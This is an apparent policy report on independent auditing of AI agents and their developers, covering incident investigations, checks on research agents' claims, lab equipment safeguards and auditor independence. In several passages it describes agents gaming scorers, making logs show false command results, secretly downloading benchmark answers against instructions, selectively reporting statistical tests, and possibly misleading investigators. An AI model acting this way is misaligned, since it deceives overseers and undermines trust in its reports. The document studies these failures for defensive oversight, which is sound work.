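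The investigation also qualifies OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, in which an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. All of these were small, obvious tests, and METR found no agent that had edited a transcript afterwards. Storing a log where agents can't reach it doesn't prevent this, because it protects only what has already been written, and these results were false before they reached the log. An auditor needs the receiving service's own log to detect them.

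Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents were targeting the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR's investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR acknowledges was the weakest part of its method. These agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summarised a malicious code submission without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also accounted for roughly 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators on purpose. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the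 reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

METR's findings about numbers and timing seem solid, because the message board and the transcripts support each other. Its anecdotes about individual agents are less certain, since an unreliable model chose and summarised many of them.

In July, METR had proposed a method for investigating such incidents. The investigator establishes which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. The OpenAI investigation covered all six of these questions, plus one that OpenAI requested about the role of ExploitGym. It left out three others from METR's proposal:

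- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it

Those three questions matter most for deciding whether to keep using a model. METR may be able to answer more of them for Anthropic, which has agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI has also said it intends to have METR review its July incident.

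Of the items in the table of audit objects, the OpenAI investigation covers behaviour across transcripts and part of behaviour on impossible tasks. It was not an audit of OpenAI itself, and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but OpenAI's own account is still the main source on why the June run was allowed to continue.

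### Judging the evidence and reporting its limits

For each criterion, the auditor can conclude that the operator met it, failed it, or left too little evidence to tell. Auditors need the last option because missing records otherwise tend to count as a pass. If the university can't produce the network logs for March, the auditor can't say that its agents stayed offline in March.

The auditor should also separate whether the operation is safe from whether the operator followed its own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes this distinction. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. A single verdict of "safe" would hide the possibility that the operator had missed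 this warning.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report and had no way to check whether it was accurate. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, so readers can see all of it.

METR had much better access in a project separate from its work on the hacking incidents, a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.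 METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

A statement of limits should be specific enough to change how someone uses the result. Readers learn much more from being told that the operator chose 285 transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, that the transcripts cover one week, and that an AI model did most of the reading than from "We reviewed a selection of transcripts." The report should also name the versions of the model and harness that the auditor tested. If the university switches to a new model the next month, the audit no longer covers the agent's behaviour, even if the findings about its network and staff still hold.

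## Auditing an agent's scientific results and its use of laboratory equipment

An auditor may confirm that the university's agent obeyed every limit and still not know whether its findings are true. The agent chooses the data, analyses them and writes the report, and it can go wrong at each stage without contacting a forbidden address or using a credential it shouldn't have.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave several research agents the same measurements of stars whose brightness varies and asked each for a program that sorts the stars into types. AI-Scientist-v2, the successor to the AI Scientist of 2024, had access to the real measurements but often developed its methods on invented data, which a network monitor would not have flagged. AI-Scientist-v2's program scored 63% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 86% for the best agent's program.

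Most unsound results are harder to spot. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines four faults in the work of AI research agents. An agent may choose a benchmark that doesn't suit the question, let test data leak into model development, report a flattering metric, or try many methods and report only the best. The study measured how often a language model could tell whether research had each fault, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

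| Fault | Correct, from the paper alone | Correct, from paper, logs and code | Sound work wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80% | 22% |
| Flattering metric | 49% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70% | 27% |

The paper alone gave the model almost no evidence to judge by. Logs and code helped a lot, but the model still flagged so much sound work that a person would have to check its verdicts.

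### Checking one claim

Provenance is the trail from each claim to the code and data behind it. Ding and colleagues expect a usable trail to include the random seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs. A screenshot or a few selected pages of transcript would not be enough.

Suppose the university agent uses the melting temperatures it collected from 500 papers to build a program that predicts the temperature for new proteins. It reports an average error of 3°C. An independent check could go like this:

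1. **Trace the claim.** The auditor finds the script, data file and output that produced the figure. If the output says 5°C, the claim has already failed.
2. **Rerun the code** in a clean environment. This confirms that the code produces the figure, but a rerun also repeats any mistake in the code.
3. **Recompute the metric.** The auditor calculates the error with a separate script and a copy of the true temperatures that the agent couldn't edit.
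4. **Test on withheld data.** The auditor runs the program on proteins that the agent never had, after checking that none of them also appears in the agent's data.
5. **Look for unreported attempts.** The auditor compares the jobs in the cluster's log with the experiments in the report.

One of DiscoveryAgent's genetics projects shows why rerunning an agent's code isn't enough to check its results. The agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as relatives. The code ran without errors, and rerunning it would have produced the same meaningless families. Someone who knew genetics had to ask how the agent had defined a family.

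Overlap between datasets is easy to miss in step 4. In an astronomy project, Queen and colleagues built a separate test set from the same sky surveys and found that 26.7% of its galaxies were also in the agent's original data. They repeated the analysis without those galaxies, and the ranking of the models did not change.

Step 5 matters because an agent can run a large number of analyses very quickly. If it tests 20 effects that don't exist, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one looks significant is

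1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If an agent ran many tests and reported only the one that succeeded, its report would look convincing. The biologist who worked with DiscoveryAgent found that it often ran many statistical tests and emphasised those that passed strict filters, instead of presenting the work as exploratory.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents sometimes satisfy a task's scoring criteria without achieving what the task was meant to measure. The paper recommends keeping metrics outside the agent's control and independently recomputing results on data chosen to expose likely exploits. Steps 3 and 4 follow that advice.

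A program may pass a test on withheld data and still rest on a wrong explanation. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) built simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics and asked an agent to infer the laws from observations. In five worlds with altered air resistance, all five of the agent's answers predicted withheld data well enough to pass, but only one was the right law. In one of these worlds, the agent's own analysis had favoured a law close to the true one, but the agent chose the textbook law because it was simpler.

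With altered gravity, the agent found the right law in four worlds out of five but passed the prediction test in only one, perhaps because small errors grow over many orbits. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, so the rates could change a lot. But even a few cases show that predicting well and explaining correctly are different achievements. If the university's agent claims to know why some proteins melt at higher temperatures, the auditor needs an experiment where rival explanations predict different results.

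### The DiscoveryAgent experiment

Tracing claims and searching for unreported attempts require a lot of reading, so Queen and colleagues built AI agents to do it. In each round of their research system, one agent tests a hypothesis by giving coding tasks and literature searches to other agents, and a scientist can choose or rewrite the hypothesis for the next round. The system saves a checkpoint at every query and keeps every version of the code. Audit agents can search these records, and in their read-only form they have no tools for editing them.

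In November 2026 Queen and colleagues reported a test of such auditing. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three systems that had classified the variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent that they had repeatedly prompted to continue. Five times for each system, they falsified a different selection of 25 claims to make its results look better, for example by inflating a number, deleting a caveat or describing a validation that never happened.

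An auditing model received the 50 claims together with that system's records and labelled each claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain". Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. The researchers scored the auditors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) with recall (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

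An auditor that flagged 25 claims and was right about 24 would score 0.96, while one that flagged all 50 would score 0.67. The auditors ran on Sol, Terra and Luna, three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

| System that made the claims | Sol, with records | Terra and Luna, with records | Sol, with the report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | 0.965 | close behind Sol | 0.268 |
| Kosmos | lower | further behind Sol | 0.135 |
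| Coding agent | lower | further behind Sol | 0.315 |

Given only the report, Sol scored worse than if it had flagged everything. It may just have been cautious, since "uncertain" counted as a miss. "Uncertain" is a reasonable verdict on a report without evidence, and an audit should allow it.

All three systems left extensive records, so the differences between them come partly from how easily an auditor could find the relevant evidence. One Kosmos claim was falsified by changing the share of stars with data in a particular colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary didn't include the true figure and only pointed to the file that did. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was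 scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people find errors. Eight machine-learning researchers had an hour each to review a paper by DiscoveryAgent that contained 36 planted errors. The four who had the paper, the code and an audit agent with access to the checkpoints found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, or about 10% of the total. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25. The second group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so the difference could be due to good records, having an AI model read them, or both.

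The audit agents also found a serious problem that nobody had planted. While DiscoveryAgent was developing a program to predict the effects of protein mutations, it downloaded the test data from the internet, against its instructions. An audit agent traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it had happened. The researchers returned to the checkpoint at the end of round 5, tightened the sandbox and continued from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

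Kosmos had also retrieved answers to this benchmark from the internet, and Queen and colleagues excluded it from that comparison. Their repair to DiscoveryAgent includes blocking websites known to hold the answers. An allowlist would be safer, because the same data may be on a site that nobody thought to block.

### What the experiment can't settle

DiscoveryAgent's developers designed its records and audit agents to work together, then compared them with records that other systems had produced for other purposes, which gave DiscoveryAgent an advantage. They checked whether its falsified claims were simply easier to detect, and its lead remained after they adjusted for difficulty. However, all the claims came from one astronomy task, and an outside group would need to repeat the test on other kinds of research.

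The test also measured only whether a report matched its records. With the gene families, the report would have matched the records because the agent had done the faulty analysis. As Queen and colleagues acknowledge, the score of 0.965 is therefore not the rate at which auditors detect bad science.

Half the claims in the test were false. The share in real research is hopefully far lower, in which case most flags could be wrong, as with alerts about rare harmful runs. If 20 of 1,000 claims were false, an auditor that caught 96.5% of them and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the true ones would flag about 19 false claims and 34 true ones. The auditor would still be useful, because checking 53 claims is much less work than checking 1,000.

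Using AI to audit AI adds the risk that both models make the same mistake. Queen and colleagues reduced this risk by using Anthropic's Claude models to falsify the claims and OpenAI's models to audit them. But they also used Sol to decide which of the human reviewers' findings matched a planted error. Sol gave the same answer in all five repeated evaluations for 53 of 54 findings, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was correct. The researchers settled the doubtful cases by hand.

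Ding and colleagues cite studies in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models and marked down critical statements. An operator should therefore choose an auditing model from a different developer and have a person check a sample of the claims it accepts, as well as those it flags.

### What other research agents leave to check

The survey by Ding and colleagues suggests that few systems could undergo an audit like this. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 67% had a disclosed method for selecting which results to report, and 38% had one for checking that a finding was new. No independent evidence was provided that any of these novelty checks worked.

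Nine of the systems reportedly used their results to decide what to do next. Seven of them based the decision on an internal score, which can improve without the science improving. Another system's developers claimed that it used its results this way but released nothing that demonstrated it. Only CAMEO, a 2020 materials-research system that predates agents based on language models, used physical measurements to choose the next experiment.

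These figures are approximate. A second coder who checked ten of the systems agreed with the first on only 60% of the codings for novelty checks and for selection, though the second coder read only the abstracts. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs. Their checklist for future papers includes registering hypotheses before the experiments, which would make unreported attempts much easier to find.

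### Limits on laboratory instruments

A physical measurement can independently check an agent's results if the instrument keeps its own record. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chooses and interprets measurements within limits approved for a whole series of experiments. Separate laboratory services run the instruments and keep the experimental records, so an auditor can compare the agent's report with records the agent didn't write.

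The instruments also need their own limits, because a correctly written command can still be dangerous. *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". A model that can write a valid heating command may not recognise the signs that a reaction is about to run out of control, as a trained chemist would. Telling the agent to be careful is a weak remedy. Ding and colleagues cite research in which agents routinely chose tools with more privileges than the task needed, and prompt instructions only partly corrected this.

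*PUDA* (2026), control software for automated laboratories, lets an agent choose a named command and set its values, but the agent can't rewrite the code that operates the device. People review that code beforehand. The software checks that the command exists and sends it only to the intended device. The university could give its agent a "heat sample" command, with a maximum of 80°C set in the reviewed code.

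The next safeguard is to simulate an experiment before running it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) presents VERID, which tests each plan in a digital copy of the laboratory. The simulation rejects plans that would overfill a container, crash the robot arm or combine chemicals that react dangerously. It applies only the rules it contains, so it will let the agent mix two incompatible chemicals if nobody has recorded that they are incompatible. VERID also matches each line of code to video of the robot and the history of each sample, so a scientist can see what physically happened at each step.

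An agent might also change a plan after it passes the simulation. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this in a physics experiment with trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. No command reaches the hardware without a token tied to its exact contents. The system issues the token automatically if every operation in the simulated script stays within preset limits for each device, but a person has to issue it for sensitive actions. If the agent then changes a pulse from 10 to 100 microseconds, the token no longer matches and the command is blocked.

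A person should approve irreversible physical steps, such as using up a rare sample, under the approval rules described earlier. The last safeguard should be an interlock, a device that physically prevents a dangerous state even if the agent, the simulation and the person are all wrong. For example, a switch can cut a heater's power at 90°C whatever command the software sends. An auditor can test the switch by heating a container of harmless oil.

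Materials, like processor time, need a quota for the whole run. For example, a pump's controller could track the total volume dispensed and stop at 100 millilitres until a person resets it. The auditor can weigh the supply bottle and compare the loss with the controller's total, which would also reveal any material that left the bottle without a command.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers commonly screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. Some suppliers don't, and not every country requires it. The university's purchasing system should therefore restrict orders to suppliers that screen, so that the agent can't choose one that doesn't.

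When an agent designs a DNA sequence, the supplier's customer check is less informative, because confirming that the university is genuine doesn't show that a scientist there understood the order. The scientist who places the order should therefore state that an agent designed the sequence. The university should also do its own screening of the sequence before the scientist decides whether to order it, and keep a single record of everything its agents have ordered, because each supplier sees only its own orders. If the laboratory has its own DNA synthesiser, no supplier is involved, so the sequence must be screened before the machine accepts it.

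Screening a DNA order can't establish what somebody intends to do with the DNA. A match to a dangerous virus may be innocent, since vaccine researchers often need parts of such viruses. An expert has to decide whether the order is legitimate, and the agent's explanation of its own order shouldn't be the only evidence.

### Committees that could review the work

Universities already have committees that approve risky research before it starts. A research ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, protects the people who take part in studies. Some research by AI agents clearly falls within such a board's remit. In *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), agents designed three psychology studies, collected data online from 288 people, analysed the data and wrote the papers.

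A board could review the tasks, consent, payment and privacy in a study like this. But boards normally approve a fixed plan, and this system can decide on follow-up experiments, so the board would have to specify which changes the agents may make without returning for approval. The second and third studies reused data from the first to test new hypotheses. A board would ask whether the participants had agreed to this, but it wouldn't normally count the hypotheses the agents had tried.

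Ethics boards usually don't review research without human participants. When they do review a study, under US federal rules they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying its findings among the risks.

A biosafety committee reviews work with hazardous organisms and engineered genetic material, so it could examine the university agent's DNA order and what the laboratory plans to do with it. It usually wouldn't review a purely chemical experiment, or an agent that designs sequences on a computer before anyone orders them. Neither committee normally checks an agent's credentials, sandbox or shutdown procedure, and the members may not have the expertise to do so.

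The university could close much of this gap by adding a security specialist to the review and making the agent's limits part of the approved plan. The plan would list the permitted instruments and materials, the quotas, and the people who may authorize each physical step. A new model or a wider limit would require another review. Some funders may eventually make such reviews a condition of their grants.

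Committees will also struggle with the number of proposals. Wehr and colleagues' system needed an average of 17 hours of processing and $114 per study, not counting about $4,500 in payments to participants. Running continuously, it could produce about 42 studies a month, and many committees meet only monthly. Committees could instead approve a series of similar experiments within strict limits, as *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* does for measurements, and separately review anything outside those limits.

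## Who audits, with what access and what independence

A university's ethics and biosafety committees depend on the institution whose research they judge, and many auditors of AI companies have the same problem. Outsiders can criticise a company more freely than insiders, who depend on it, but often have little of the access that insiders have.

### Four kinds of auditor

The table shows typical arrangements. Contracts vary and are often confidential, so a particular audit may differ.

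| | Internal audit | Outside firm hired by the developer | Embedded evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | the company | the company | the company or the evaluator's own donors | taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope | management or the board | the contract, largely on the company's terms | the company and the evaluator, by negotiation | the institute and the company, unless a law decides |
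| What the auditor sees | potentially everything | often one model and selected documents | internal models, code, records and some staff | early models, sometimes without safeguards |
| Who may publish | the company | whoever the contract names | the evaluator, after the company removes confidential material | the institute, within agreed limits |
| Who can end the work | management | the company, subject to the contract | either side, the company by withdrawing access | either side, if the agreement is voluntary |

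These categories overlap because "embedded" describes where an evaluator works and how much it sees, not who pays. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and is paying them, whereas the non-profit METR uses its own money.

Internal auditors can start quickly and know where to look. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider them too close to the company to reassure outsiders. They cite Boeing, which certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the safety regulator, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The surveys show why a company's own inspectors might keep quiet, though they don't show that this pressure caused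 the crashes.

An outside firm is more independent of the developer, though it may lose a client by publishing bad news. OpenAI says it lets outside testers use their own methods, but Brundage and colleagues found that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

A government institute may need a company's cooperation even if it doesn't need its money. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's agreements with both institutes are voluntary. Under one of them, CAISI got early access to an OpenAI agent and later red-teamed the released version. If OpenAI withdrew that access, an institute without legal powers could test only what any customer can use.

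### What each kind of access can show

| What the auditor can use | A conclusion it can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | the model did something dangerous when asked | whether it could do worse with better prompts or no safeguards |
| Internal versions, visible reasoning, safeguards off | what the model could do if its safeguards failed | what the company's own agents do |
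| Transcripts and service logs | what agents did in the recorded runs | runs missing from the records |
| Live configurations and permissions | what agents can reach today | what they could reach last month |
| Training records and saved versions of the model | whether training rewarded a bad habit, and when the habit appeared | why staff let the training continue |
| Staff interviews, messages and decision records | who knew of a warning and what they did about it | whatever staff don't know or won't say |

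Brundage and colleagues call the first row "black-box" access. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its visible reasoning, and "white-box" access adds its weights and full internal activity. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, source code, logs and company documents. An auditor of agents probably needs outside-the-box access most, because the failures of 2026 came largely from network connections and human decisions.

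If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, so that the company gains nothing by hiding a weakness instead of revealing it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

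| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system, some internal documents | dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in documentation | undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | months; gray-box access, samples of logs, interviews in several departments | sloppy practice, cherry-picked results | problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
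| AAL-3, high | years; white-box access, any process or relevant employee, continuous monitoring | most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | deception that also compromises the monitoring | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous; adds hardware checks and surprise inspections by independent teams | deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | entirely new ways to evade the checks | several million dollars a year |

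An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for companies at or near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The lower levels are vulnerable to "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company. For example, an AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol in July could have been accurate and still missed the unreleased research model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

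The levels also bundle features, such as access and duration, that real audits combine differently. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. This was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, which resembles AAL-2, but for only three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1. An audit report should therefore state the audit's length, access and scope separately, even if it also gives a level.

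### Anthropic, Accenture and the evaluators' letter

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

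Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners through the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which they had created to bring Claude to large companies. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude's adoption. Anthropic also lists Accenture in its Claude Partner Network, a group of consulting and technology firms that help customers use Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping companies adopt the models it will evaluate.

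On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for several evaluators with different expertise, protection from retaliation, publication with only limited redactions, and the same level of access as highly privileged employees. It also says evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies.

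Accenture appears to fail that last condition. The letter doesn't define "significant", but a programme to train 30,000 consultants would be hard to call minor. Anthropic's payments for the evaluation itself would not break the letter's rules, which forbid only payment that depends on the findings.

Some signatories run evaluation organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work, including Transluce, which OpenAI later chose. These signatories would benefit from a rule that excludes large consulting firms, though that doesn't make the rule wrong.

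According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it is funding Accenture's evaluation work directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* adds that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic plans to use other evaluators under different funding arrangements. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the tests, and says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

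Pooled funding would solve only part of the problem, because Accenture would still profit from Claude's success. Using several evaluators is better, provided some of them examine the same questions. If Accenture alone tests the safeguards while METR studies something else, no independent evaluator has checked Accenture's conclusion.

### What happened in financial auditing

Financial auditors also read confidential records to judge whether a company's public claims are true. Brundage and colleagues use the energy company Enron as a warning. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing $52 million if it upset Enron. The consulting also meant that Andersen could end up auditing work it had helped design.

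Accenture has a different conflict of interest because it earns consulting income from businesses that use Claude. A damaging report could hurt those sales as well as its relationship with Anthropic. But Accenture has many other clients and a similar partnership with OpenAI, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small firm could.

After Enron collapsed, the United States restricted consulting by auditors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect them, but auditors still depend on their clients. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found careless or box-ticking work, and the scandal at the payments company Wirecard again showed the danger of relying on a few large clients. Financial audits also have a weak record of detecting fraud, although much of the public believes they rule it out.

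Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15% of their income. If all clients pay equal fees, a firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15%. An auditor that works only on frontier AI may struggle to find seven, so Brundage and colleagues suggest the limit might have to be higher. Auditors could also take on other work, but not consulting for the companies they audit.

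Another solution is for somebody else to pay. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, funds run by regulators and levies on the industry. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives.

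That answers the concern about money but not the one about personal ties. METR also depends on companies for access. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Even an unpaid auditor has some reason to be lenient if the company can exclude it from future audits.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under September's White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. Each organisation has its own subject:

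- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

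In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be useful, but it is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

The terms for Apollo are the clearest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team will get relevant code and data, training records that include the rewards models received, and saved model versions to question. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it is unflattering.

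Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from them, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics consider the assessors' access much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies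 that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

I think the critics are right about the pledge. The training records could still support useful conclusions about how models learn bad habits, but the restrictions on conversations and messages make it hard to find out who ignored a warning. An engineer who saw something troubling may well stay silent if the evaluator has to tell OpenAI that the engineer made contact.

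The pilot is also shorter than some researchers want. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for escalating urgent concerns. It suggests starting with three areas: how a company monitors its internal agents, what controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. Apollo, METR and Transluce mostly cover monitoring and alignment. None of them focuses mainly on the permissions of OpenAI's agents, although such permissions contributed to the July breach.

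By early December 2026, METR and Redwood had completed their summer pilot at OpenAI, and METR had finished its study of Anthropic's research. Apollo had announced its pilot without giving a start date. No news coverage reported that Accenture's evaluators had begun, and Anthropic had promised more details once they did.

### Trade secrets, security and too few auditors

Companies worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, especially if the same organisation works for several developers. In the summer pilot, OpenAI had staff accompany the METR and Redwood researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary given to the public. The evaluators couldn't independently reveal what it had removed. These terms protected OpenAI's secrets but left readers poorly informed, and Apollo's right to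 explain redactions is a clear improvement.

A secure enclave can reduce the need for trust between an auditor and a company. It is a protected computing environment in which the auditor can run agreed tests on a model without being able to copy it, and the company can't see the test questions. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software for this, but only on small systems outside production. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses the use of an enclave in an audit involving Google DeepMind. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage directs, took no payment for its work on the project. An enclave works well for testing a model, but it can't replace interviews or a search through old incident tickets.

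Wider access creates a security risk even if every auditor is honest, because each new account gives an attacker another credential to steal. An auditor's permissions should therefore be as narrow and short-lived as an agent's. A company could exaggerate this risk to keep auditors out, so Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access quickly.

The shortage of auditors will take longer to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of assessment at the end of 2025. They put Apollo's staff at 15 to 20, so a team of six would have been at least 30% of the organisation, though Apollo may have grown since. Accenture's size is a serious argument in its favour, because a large firm can recruit and train people faster than a small non-profit.

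Many other experts have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. Excluding all of them would make the shortage worse, so Brundage and colleagues would let former employees do narrow technical work under supervision, but would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. They also suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills.

### Who inspects the auditors

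Even an independent auditor takes on the same risks as a developer when it runs an agent with its safeguards off. AISI and Irregular were both testing other organisations' models in 2026 when their test environments, which had live internet connections, failed.

Auditors who run dangerous tests should pass the same connection tests and shutdown drills as the companies they audit. The developer should check the auditor's test environment before handing over a model, but it shouldn't be the only inspector, because it could invent safety concerns to delay an unwelcome test. A second auditor or a government institute could inspect the environment and give the result to the developer and the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for auditors that could have a second team repeat an audit. For audits that involve running agents, its inspectors should examine the sandbox as well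 as the paperwork.

Auditors also need to keep some test questions secret, since a developer that sees them could train its next model to pass. But someone has to watch a dangerous run live, and the developer may have the best monitoring tools. The developer could supply the monitor and the auditor could run it, with an automatic alert to both if an agent crosses the agreed boundary. The alert would identify the run and the connection the agent tried to make, without including the test questions.

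## Which laws can compel AI developers

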